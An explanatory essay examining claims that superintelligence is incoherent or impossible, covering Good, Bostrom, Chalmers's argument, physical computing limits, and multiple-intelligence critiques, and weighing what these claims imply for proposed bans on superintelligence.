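# Claims that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, and what they imply for a ban

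## What would be banned, and four ways to say it cannot exist

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies have made it their stated goal. Since October 2025, a large and politically mixed group of scientists, campaigners and legislators has asked governments to ban it, mainly because nobody knows how to control such a system. Some opponents argue, for example, that a ban might slow medical research or give a rival country the lead. Some critics make the more basic objection that superintelligence cannot exist, or that the term doesn't refer to anything definite, so a ban would prohibit nothing.

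That objection comes in several versions, and they do not stand or fall together.

### Good, Bostrom and the meaning of the word

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then, he wrote, "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. Writers on AI now use "intelligence explosion" for any feedback process in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate.

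Good defined a kind of machine there and then predicted what would happen once somebody built one. A reader can accept the definition and reject the prediction, and much of the later argument goes wrong because people treat the two as inseparable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" where Good wrote "ultraintelligent machine". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and leaves open how anyone would build it. *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that most later discussion starts from, defines it as an intellect whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Because of the word "virtually", a machine that far outdid everyone at everything except blending perfume would meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's.

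Both definitions require a machine to outperform humans by a wide margin and across a broad range of tasks. According to Bostrom, Scrabble programs had surpassed the best human players by 2002, but they aren't superintelligent because they only play Scrabble. Both definitions concern only performance, so a machine could meet either one without being conscious or wanting anything.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence, requiring only that AI roughly match humans across most cognitive tasks. The 2025 paper *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* criticizes the literature for often using the two terms interchangeably. Mixing them up causes problems in arguments about a ban, because under the definitions used here, a law against superintelligence would still allow a company to build a machine that does an average office worker's job about as well as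 the worker.

Bostrom suggested that AI might pass the human level without slowing down. The experts in the surveys he collected were more cautious. Taken together, they gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI, and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. Some researchers also set a higher bar for superintelligence than Bostrom did. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes a system more capable than large organisations of people.

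### The call for a ban, and an answer to it

The campaign took its present form on 22 October 2025 with the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. The signatories ask for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which should stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

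Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes a mixed group of signatories, including Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. By July 2026, more than 71,000 people had signed. In a US poll released by the institute, 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the unregulated status quo. A campaigning organisation's own poll deserves some caution, but the margin is wide.

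Whether this amounts to a "ban" is debatable. In the institute's launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell denies that it is a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. But the prohibition has no end date, and the people who would have to satisfy its conditions do not control when that happens, so it would work as a ban until then. The two conditions do not address whether superintelligence could be built. The organisers assumed it could be, and according to the announcement, leading experts expect such systems in less than ten years.

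In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US bill that would outlaw superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill did not yet have a number when they announced it, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

By then, the online magazine Persuasion had already published a debate over whether superintelligence is possible. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to keep humans in control of advanced AI. On 24 June 2026, Miotti argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that governments should ban it by treaty, because no technique in sight would let people keep control of AI vastly more capable than they are. Miotti added that governments could enforce such a treaty because the most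 advanced chips come from a very narrow supply chain and the largest data centres are visible in satellite images.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, replied in July under the line "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Kaplan (2026) argues that the fear behind the treaty rests on three mistaken beliefs: that intelligence is measurable, that AI could improve itself without limit, and that machines will form goals of their own. He thinks governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave "superintelligence" out of the law.

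Kaplan's headline claim is weaker than it sounds, because legislatures can ban things that do not exist. Many countries forbid the reproductive cloning of human beings, although nobody has credibly cloned one. The claim counts against a treaty only if it means that superintelligence cannot exist, or that nothing could fit the word. The argument about goals supports neither claim. Kaplan writes that a superintelligent AI, if somebody did construct one, would just sit there waiting for input. That is a reason to think such a machine would be safe, and it assumes that one exists. The two remaining objections, about measurement and self-improvement, are quite different from each other.

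### Four claims

At least four separate claims turn up in disputes of this kind, often within a page of each other.

1. The incoherence claim: "more intelligent than humans" has no definite meaning, so nothing could satisfy it. Kaplan, for example, regards intelligence as a subjective judgment, like "beauty" or "virtue".
2. Impossibility in principle: logic, mathematics or physics rules superintelligence out. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns true statements that a formal system cannot prove, shows that no machine can equal a human mind.
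3. Practical impossibility: nothing forbids superintelligence, but nobody will be able to build it. Someone who expects the chips, the electricity or the training data to run out first holds this view.
4. The denial of an intelligence explosion: superintelligence may be possible, but it will not arrive through AI improving AI at an accelerating rate. Kaplan again supplies the example, with the remark that virtually all real processes settle into an equilibrium.

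The incoherence claim differs from the others because it is about a phrase. Physics can rule out a perpetual-motion machine because we know what one would be. If "more intelligent than any human" has no meaning, no theorem can show that such a machine is impossible, because the theorem would have no subject. A critic can still reasonably argue both that the phrase is meaningless and that, under any meaning its defenders give it, such a machine would be impossible. But these claims need separate arguments, and evidence for one does not strengthen the other.

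Criticism of the concept of AGI can be mistaken for the claim that superintelligence is incoherent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) calls AGI a flawed concept even in "its most coherent formulation", and its co-authors include Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics about current AI methods. The paper questions whether humans are general in the first place, and so considers "as general as a human" a poor target. It instead recommends AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. Anyone who thinks that is achievable has conceded most of what Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires.

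Impossibility in principle and practical impossibility are harder to tell apart, because people express both by saying "never". Bostrom's 2014 summary of expert opinion mentioned practitioners who were confident that human-level AI would never happen and others who thought it "indefinitely far off". It also mentioned interviewees who found the notion of a human level "ill-defined or misleading". These doubts carry over to superintelligence, since a machine that cannot match ordinary people cannot far outperform the best of them. But someone who says "never" might mean that a law of nature rules the machine out, or only that engineers are not capable of building it, and the two claims need different support. An argument from principle has to cover every possible device, including one that copies whatever brains do. If it is sound, it stays sound however much money anyone spends. A practical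 argument is a forecast about budgets, materials and human ingenuity, so it can go out of date as these change.

One of the oldest practical objections is economic. Good reports that B. V. Bowden told British television viewers in August 1962 that a machine as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because people already have an easier way of making human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could get ultraintelligence for about double the cost. Neither man was arguing about what logic or physics permits.

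Bostrom also took practical doubt seriously. The surveyed experts put the chance of human-level AI by 2075 at 90%, and Bostrom thought this left too little chance that it would arrive later or still not exist by 2100. That was a reasonable position in 2014, but nearly all the systems that anyone would now cite as evidence for or against it came later. Genewein and colleagues, in a more recent report, still allow for such doubt. They write that progress under the current approach might reach its natural limits by the end of the decade, though they think it might equally well continue.

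The same report shows why someone can deny an intelligence explosion without denying that superintelligence is possible. Genewein and colleagues call sustained runaway growth a strong assumption, and they expect that friction would normally flatten growth well before it became infinite. Yet they treat superintelligence as a serious prospect, because self-improvement is only one of the four routes they discuss. AI developers might also get there by scaling up existing methods, finding a new approach, or linking very large numbers of AI agents into a collective. Those routes would remain even if Kaplan is right that self-improvement levels off.

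If physics forbids superintelligence, then nobody will build it and no intelligence explosion will produce it. The reverse does not follow, because people could build superintelligence slowly, without an explosion, and it could be physically possible even if nobody ever builds it.

### Three verdicts on a ban

From premises like these, people reach three verdicts on a ban.

One possible conclusion is that a ban would be harmless. If nothing can meet the law's definition of superintelligence, nobody can break the law, and nobody loses anything by obeying it. This fits best with the claim that superintelligence is impossible in principle, and it assumes that the law forbids only superintelligence itself. But Miotti's treaty would need inspectors to monitor chips and data centres, which people use for many other purposes.

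Another is that a ban would be pointless, because a law against something impossible prevents no harm. It may also take attention away from real harms. Kaplan worries that talk of an apocalypse will drown out the more sober deliberation that AI needs. Someone who denies only the intelligence explosion can't conclude that a ban would be pointless or harmless, because a superintelligence that took forty years to build would still be something for the law to prevent.

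The last is that the ban would be ill-defined, so developers, inspectors and courts could not tell what it covered. This verdict fits the incoherence claim but does not depend on it, because a word can have a meaning and still be too vague for a statute. Kaplan asks what Miotti proposes to ban, "exactly", given that no test separates current systems from superintelligent ones or identifies the research that leads to them. An ill-defined ban could still be strong. Kaplan thinks the only effective way to apply this one would be to stop all related research and pull the leading AI systems from the market.

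## The case that superintelligence is possible

A fairly simple argument for the possibility of superintelligence starts from the fact that human brains are physical objects that produce human intelligence. If people could build a machine that does what a brain does, they could probably improve it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split this reasoning into numbered steps so that an opponent would have to say which step fails.

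### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as the average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one even further above the most intelligent person, perhaps as far as that person is above a mouse. This is a higher bar than Bostrom's, since a machine could greatly outperform every human expert without being as far above them as they are above mice. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained in a piece for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers refused to define any of the three terms. Chalmers did define them in the published paper.

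The argument runs:

1. People will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He adds that each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of interest, or somebody preventing it. A reader asking only whether superintelligence is possible can ignore the timings and read "will" as "could", which makes every premise easier to defend.

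The best support for Premise 1 comes from whole brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough that the simulation behaves roughly as the brain would. Chalmers reasons that the brain is a machine (a complex system whose parts follow laws), that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulation that behaves like an intelligent person counts as AI. The second claim is the easiest to doubt, and Chalmers defends it by arguing that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes.

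In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), the physicist Matthew Fox defends the physical Church–Turing thesis, which supports Chalmers here. It holds that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can compute anything that any physical system can compute. Fox reasons that quantum mechanics seems to underlie everything, that quantum computers can simulate any quantum system, and that ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers. But an ordinary computer may need exponentially more time to do so. Simulating a brain particle by particle could therefore be possible in principle but infeasible in practice. A practical simulation might have to be much coarser, say of neurons, and still preserve the behaviour that matters.

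Brain emulation is still an argument that human-level machine intelligence can exist. People could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, and we know that at least one design for human-level intelligence works because billions of people have human brains.

Chalmers's other argument for premise 1 is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He grants that this argument fails if evolution needed an enormous amount of luck or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. The luck objection is somewhat persuasive, because any creatures able to ask the question would find that evolution had succeeded on their own planet, however rare such success was. It weakens the emulation argument much less, because that argument starts from brains that already exist.

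For premise 2, Chalmers relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but there is no obvious way to improve it to get more intelligent children. Machine learning looks extendible, because people who reached human-level intelligence with it could then improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

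Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because beyond some point, making the copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. This leaves a gap in the argument, since emulation is the best evidence that a machine could reach human level, but other methods look easier to extend. Chalmers gives two reasons to expect an extendible method. He thinks that if human-level AI is possible at all, some learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce it. He also expects emulations to help people find one, since researchers could study them, modify them or run them on faster hardware. Both claims are plausible, but neither follows from the fact that brains exist.

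Chalmers supports premise 3 with Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Superintelligence could be possible without such an explosion, but only if intelligence can exceed the human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit an upper limit on intelligence. There are also specific reasons to think biology limits brains. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, digital components can run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster, and they don't have to fit inside a skull.

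### Faster, more numerous, or better

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, each described in an EA Forum entry. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, "but much faster" (*Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent" (*Quality superintelligence*).

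Speed and collective superintelligence need no new kind of thought. Suppose engineers had an emulation of one good researcher. Faster chips would speed it up, and more chips would let them run more copies. According to *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed could do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. The arithmetic is about right, since eight hours times a million is roughly 900 years.

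One objection is that greater speed and greater numbers do not add up to greater intelligence. A mouse's brain running a million times faster would presumably still not learn algebra, and neither would a million mice. Chalmers likewise stipulates that a system does not become more intelligent just by running faster.

If superintelligence means greatly outperforming the best humans at cognitive tasks, then speed matters on tasks where people are limited by time. An emulated mathematician who does a year's work in an hour outperforms the original by any ordinary standard. But speed doesn't help with a problem that the mathematician could never have solved, no matter how long they worked.

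It is hard to say how many problems are like that. Fox points out that a rote worker with pen and paper can carry out any Turing machine's instructions. A patient enough person could therefore execute any program, including a superintelligent one. But the worker wouldn't need to understand the program, and someone would have to write it first. The example doesn't show that ordinary human thinking, sped up, would come up with every idea that a quality superintelligence could.

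Adding researchers also has limits. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reported counting significant advances in four different lists and finding that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so by this count thousands of times more scientists produced about the same number of major advances. The reader had not published the analysis, which is a reason for caution. Another participant, who had worked on graphene, a one-atom-thick form of carbon, thought scientists had simply made the easy discoveries first. Many people could do the early experiments, but a few years later a publishable result required "insanely hard" fabrication. The same participant doubted that science would keep up its current pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. That seems right, and it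 suggests that extra researchers help, but much less than in proportion to their number.

A mind running ten thousand times faster than ours would also have to wait for physical processes, and a chemical reaction that takes a day would seem to it to take about 27 years. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* makes a related point about technology. The research group finds it quite plausible that AI would leave human experts far behind once it had automated all AI research, but questions whether a shortage of very able workers is the main thing holding technology back. Someone could share this doubt about how quickly superintelligence would change the world and still accept that superintelligence is possible.

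Bostrom answers the worry about speed and numbers by arguing that any of the three forms could eventually produce the others. A large, fast population of human-like researchers might not be a quality superintelligence, but it could spend centuries of thinking time trying to build one. This assumes that human-like minds can find the design. The evidence that better minds are possible is an analogy with the gap between humans and other animals. That gap shows that one brain can do things another can't do at any speed, but not that there is another such step above us, although it would be odd if humans were the last.

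### How much room physics leaves

If the brain already computed about as much as physics allows, faster or larger machines would be out of the question. The best-known limit of this kind is Landauer's principle, which concerns the energy cost of erasing information. To erase one bit, a machine must release at least *kT* ln 2 of energy into its surroundings, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 K, this gives

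*kT* ln 2 ≈ (1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K) × (310 K) × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave an estimate in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each receives a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

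After consulting more than thirty experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on how much computation the brain does. For example, scaling up one detailed model of a single neuron to the whole brain gives an estimate of about 10²¹ FLOP per second.

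The figure of 7 × 10²¹ counts bit erasures and the figure of 10¹⁵ counts FLOP. There is no fixed conversion between the two, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that the brain works several million times below the physical limit. A standard 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers on current digital designs erases about 512. In principle, a computer could do the same arithmetic while erasing almost nothing, by keeping enough information to reconstruct its inputs. The brain also may not do anything that resembles a FLOP.

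Carlsmith compares estimating the FLOPs needed to match the brain from the bits it erases to estimating the bricks needed for a new bridge from the mortar in the old one. This works only if the old bridge is made of brick. Several experts he consulted thought that matching the brain would take far less than one FLOP per bit erased, but they were judging how brains probably work, and Landauer's principle does not imply their conclusion.

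A fairer comparison uses FLOP on both sides. A conventional computer running at the Landauer limit at body temperature, on the roughly 20 watts a brain uses, could do between about 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second, depending on how many bits each operation erased. If 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match a brain, and 8-bit precision is sufficient, that computer could match between ten thousand and a million brains. If matching a brain takes 10²¹, the advantage disappears. But machines do not have to run on 20 watts, and 20 megawatts would allow a million times as many operations.

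The ultimate limits are much further away. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, if it could use all the energy in its mass. Lloyd does not guarantee that anyone will get near this figure, and Carlsmith considers it too high to be informative about brains.

These numbers measure computing power, which a machine can have plenty of without being intelligent. By 2020, the world's fastest supercomputers could perform more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's main range, and a $10,000 chip could perform about 10¹⁴. If Carlsmith is right, the main thing missing by then was probably the right software, although a computer matching the brain would also need enough memory and fast enough connections between its parts. The physics rules out one argument for impossibility, that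 the human brain already uses nearly all the computation nature permits.

### Where a sceptic has to disagree

Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible in principle has to reject premise 1, or else claim that intelligence stops near the human level.

Lucas, the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human thought goes beyond what some or all computing machines can do. Chalmers replies that AI does not have to be a conventional computer. Penrose, for instance, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he still regards it as a mechanical system. Engineers could therefore try to build a device that uses the same processes. To prove from Penrose's view that superintelligence is impossible, a sceptic would have to explain why only biological tissue can use those processes.

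The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block worried instead that an emulation might behave exactly like a person without having a mind. For this argument, Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, much as Good and Bostrom do in their definitions.

A dualist, who believes that the mind is partly non-physical, has grounds to reject premise 1 only if non-physical processes affect what people do and engineers cannot reproduce or imitate those effects. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this stronger version. He does not consider the matter settled.

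Other sceptics accept that machines could match us but hold that nothing could do much better. They need to explain why the limit would fall so close to the human level, since human brains evolved with slow neurons and had to fit inside a small skull. A limit on reasoning alone wouldn't be enough to support their view, because a machine that reasoned no better than the best human could still work far faster and run as many copies at once.

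Kaplan's complaint that intelligence is a subjective judgment challenges an assumption Chalmers makes before premise 1, that one system can be more intelligent than another. Chalmers anticipated this objection and restated the argument in terms of specific abilities, such as programming and particular kinds of reasoning. That version requires an ability that makes a system better at building systems with more of that same ability. It also requires the other abilities people care about to increase along with it. Chalmers calls the extent of that correlation an open question.

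Someone who thinks superintelligence is possible but out of practical reach can accept nearly all of this. The argument doesn't estimate the resources needed to build a brain emulation or specify which algorithm to write. Even the amount of computation needed to run a finished system is a poor guide to the amount needed to create it. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition system that needed about a billion times more computation to train than to classify a single picture. Timing is also hard to predict. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted an intelligence explosion by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Chalmers was more cautious; in 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

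Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles to superintelligence were a lack of motivation or a decision to prevent it, perhaps by "legal, financial, and military means". A ban is one of the defeaters he allowed for, so a campaigner can accept his argument and still hope to prevent superintelligence. He doubted that prevention would work indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent superintelligence, because a foreign power might then develop it first.

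## The claim that intelligence has no single scale

Chalmers's argument assumes that one mind can be more intelligent than another. Some critics say this comparison is meaningless when the minds are as different as a person's and a computer's. Their objection doesn't depend on an obstacle in physics or engineering, because if humans have no position on a scale of intelligence, nothing can be above them on it.

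### Kelly and Kaplan

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog The Technium, that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a "meaningless concept".

Kelly compares the belief in a scale of intelligence to the old picture of evolution as a ladder, with fish below reptiles, reptiles below mammals, and humans at the top. That picture is wrong, because every living species has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it. To show that intelligence has no ladder either, he asks how anyone would rank animals such as a parrot, an octopus, a blue whale and a gorilla. Nobody has scientific evidence for any order. Researchers have many separate measures of how animals think, and humans don't come first on all of them. For example, Kelly writes that squirrels can remember the exact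 locations of several thousand acorns for years.

Machines are just as uneven. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and a search engine beats everyone at recall, but nobody calls either superhuman, because people do many other things better. Kelly expects later AI to follow this pattern, with hundreds of new kinds of mind, each far ahead of us in some respects and behind in others. He predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He points out that after two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift us, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

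Kaplan reaches a similar conclusion through psychology. In Persuasion, he writes that "intelligence" covers a range of competencies that may not be quantifiable, and that comparing machines with people is "a fool's errand". He accepts that machines are good at particular tasks, but he distrusts the benchmarks (standard tests developers use to compare AI systems) because a program that passes the bar exam may still be unable to practise law.

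Both men make comparisons that their own position seems to rule out. Kelly's prediction that no machine will do everything better is an ordinary claim about the future that a single machine could refute. He also concedes that the chance of a runaway superhuman AI is "greater than zero", but a meaningless idea would have no probability. Kaplan's remark about the bar exam is a fair criticism of the exam, but it assumes that some people and machines are better at practising law than others, and that the exam fails to identify them. Kaplan also says that AI tests software for security flaws at "superhuman speeds".

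Both doubt that anyone can combine results on different tasks into one overall judgment, not that a machine can be better than a person at a given task.

### Gardner and the general factor

Kaplan cites the psychologist Howard Gardner for this, whose 1983 book *Frames of Mind* proposed that people have several distinct intelligences. Gardner now lists eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal, intrapersonal (understanding one's own feelings) and naturalistic (understanding the natural world). Teachers embraced the theory. According to Big Think's *Who owns intelligence?*, psychologists mostly ignored it, and a few called it pseudoscience.

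Critics' main objection to Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences is statistical. When psychologists give many people tests of abilities such as reasoning, vocabulary and spatial thinking, those who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. In the 1920s Charles Spearman named this pattern *g*, for general intelligence. This general factor is a single statistical dimension that explains much of the variation in scores across many tests. If Gardner's intelligences were separate, a person's score on one should do little to predict their score on another. Studies of this kind have not shown the intelligences to be independent, as Waterhouse (2023) points out in *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth*. No one has looked directly for a brain basis for each one, either.

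Gardner's defenders have some evidence from neuroscience. *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education* matches more than 500 studies of brain function to the skills involved in the eight intelligences. But brain activity that goes with musical skill doesn't show that musical skill varies independently of the other skills. The same article also acknowledges that no tests measure the eight intelligences, while *g* has a century of test data. In *The "Science" of Human Intelligence*, Gardner (2024) calls his theory a work of synthesis rather than science. He accepts what a standard textbook reports about IQ tests and what they predict, but objects to the idea that such tests are the only way to study the mind.

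Intelligence can have many dimensions and still have a general one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe a popular compromise in which abilities form a hierarchy, with the general factor, *g*, at the top and more specialised abilities below it. Someone can have a high *g*, which helps with everything, and also an unusually good ear for music.

The general factor describes how people differ from one another, so it is still not the universal scale that Kaplan says is missing. An IQ score gives a person's position in a human population, with the average set at 100 and each standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, set at 15 points. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average, and no test could establish that, because there are no people at that level to compare with. People who are good at arithmetic also tend to have good vocabularies,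 but machines needn't share this pattern, and a calculator has no vocabulary at all. Whether scores on different tests correlate across modern AI systems is an empirical question. So *g* is good evidence against Gardner's strong claim about people, but fairly weak evidence that a person and a machine belong on one scale.

Gardner does not draw Kaplan's conclusion. Big Think reports that, in a new preface for the April 2026 edition of *Frames of Mind*, he says language models already show at least four of his eight intelligences: musical, spatial, naturalistic and bodily-kinesthetic. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), he also expects machines to do most cognitive work so well that "whether we do them as humans will be optional", though he doesn't expect them to take over respect and ethics. One can evidently believe in many intelligences and still expect machines to excel at most of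 them.

### Whether humans are general

In a related argument, LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that general intelligence does not exist, because the phrase means human-level intelligence and humans are highly specialised. He said our sense that we are general is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, at which people "suck" because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves.

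Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, expanded on this in February 2026. They write that people call themselves general for two reasons: an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, and humans as a species can learn to specialise in anything from plumbing to mathematics. They call both reasons circular, because people define generality by what humans do and then use humans as the model of it. Evolution made us good at what kept us alive. Walking feels easier to us than chess, but chess is much easier for a computer. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, because it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that beats him.

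From there they go on to definitions of AGI, and require that a useful one pass three tests:

- Feasibility: it must describe something that could exist.
- Consistency: if it claims generality, it must be general in a meaningful way.
- Assessability: there must be a clear way to measure progress towards it.

Most well-known definitions fail at least one of these criteria. Matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" fails on consistency, because a well-educated adult isn't general. Skill in every computable environment fails on feasibility, because no finite system could have it. In support, the paper also cites the no-free-lunch theorem, a proof that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", fails on assessability, because testers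 would have to keep up with a growing list of jobs.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already replied to LeCun's podcast remarks. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him calling LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accusing LeCun of confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis agrees that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. By "general" he means that a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards brains and current AI models as approximate Turing machines, so both would qualify. He also finds it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

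Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, it has limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They have a point about Hassabis's standard, which is very easy to meet because a cheap laptop with unlimited memory and time could also run any learning program. Their own standard is so strict that nothing could meet it. Nearly all the possible problems that humans can't handle are ones nobody will ever want to solve.

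Much of this is a dispute over the word "general", and superintelligence doesn't depend on how that dispute is resolved. By definition, a superintelligent machine greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, whether or not that ability counts as general. LeCun's chess example supports the other side. When he says that people are bad at chess and computers are good at it, he is comparing people with machines, which Kaplan says can't sensibly be done. The example also shows that human skill is not the upper limit, at least in chess.

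The paper's case for specialisation has a similar gap, because superintelligence has to beat people, and it can do that while losing to narrower machines. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will probably lose to a specialist at each. Kelly makes the same point with a Swiss Army knife, which does many things and none of them very well. That may be true, but a family car is also slower than a racing car and carries less than a lorry, and it is still faster than a pedestrian and carries more. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a broad system could match the specialists by containing them and sending each problem to the right one. Software can do this far more easily than Kelly's industrial machines, which would have to carry all their tools around.

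The authors call their preferred goal "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". Such a system would learn to beat humans at human tasks and would also learn useful tasks that humans can't do at all. The authors would measure it by how fast it picks up new skills. In one respect this is more ambitious than superintelligence, which only has to beat humans at nearly all tasks. The goal also differs in that it concerns what a system can learn rather than what it can already do, and the authors would accept a collection of specialists instead of one mind. But anyone who wants to ban superintelligence would surely also want to ban a system that could quickly learn to beat people at everything they do.

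### Comparing minds without a single scale

Even if intelligence has many dimensions, it does not follow that nothing can be more intelligent than humans. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. Suppose, for example, that a human and two machines each do four tasks, and judges mark each task out of 100.

| Task | Human | Machine A | Machine B |
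|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| Writing software | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| Diagnosing illness | 70 | 85 | 90 |
| Negotiating contracts | 80 | 90 | 50 |

To turn four marks into one score, somebody has to decide how much each task counts. Let the weights be *w*₁ to *w*₄, none of them negative, adding up to 1. Machine A's lead over the human is then

20*w*₁ + 25*w*₂ + 15*w*₃ + 10*w*₄.

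Every term is zero or more, and the total can't fall below 10. People who disagree completely about what intelligence is, and therefore about the weights, will still agree that A ranks higher. They don't need to trust the marks either, because A would still have beaten the human at negotiation if the judges had marked it twice as harshly. Dominance requires only that someone can tell which of two performances was better on each task.

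Machine B's lead over the human is

30*w*₁ + 40*w*₂ + 20*w*₃ − 30*w*₄.

B beats the human by 15 points if the four tasks are weighted equally. But the human wins if negotiation counts for more than half of the total and the other three tasks share the rest equally. Whether B is "smarter" than the human therefore depends on what one cares about, as Kaplan and Kelly say. Similarly, A beats B by 2.5 points with equal weights, but B wins if negotiation gets no weight. There may be no fact about which machine is more intelligent, but A clearly outperforms the human on these tasks.

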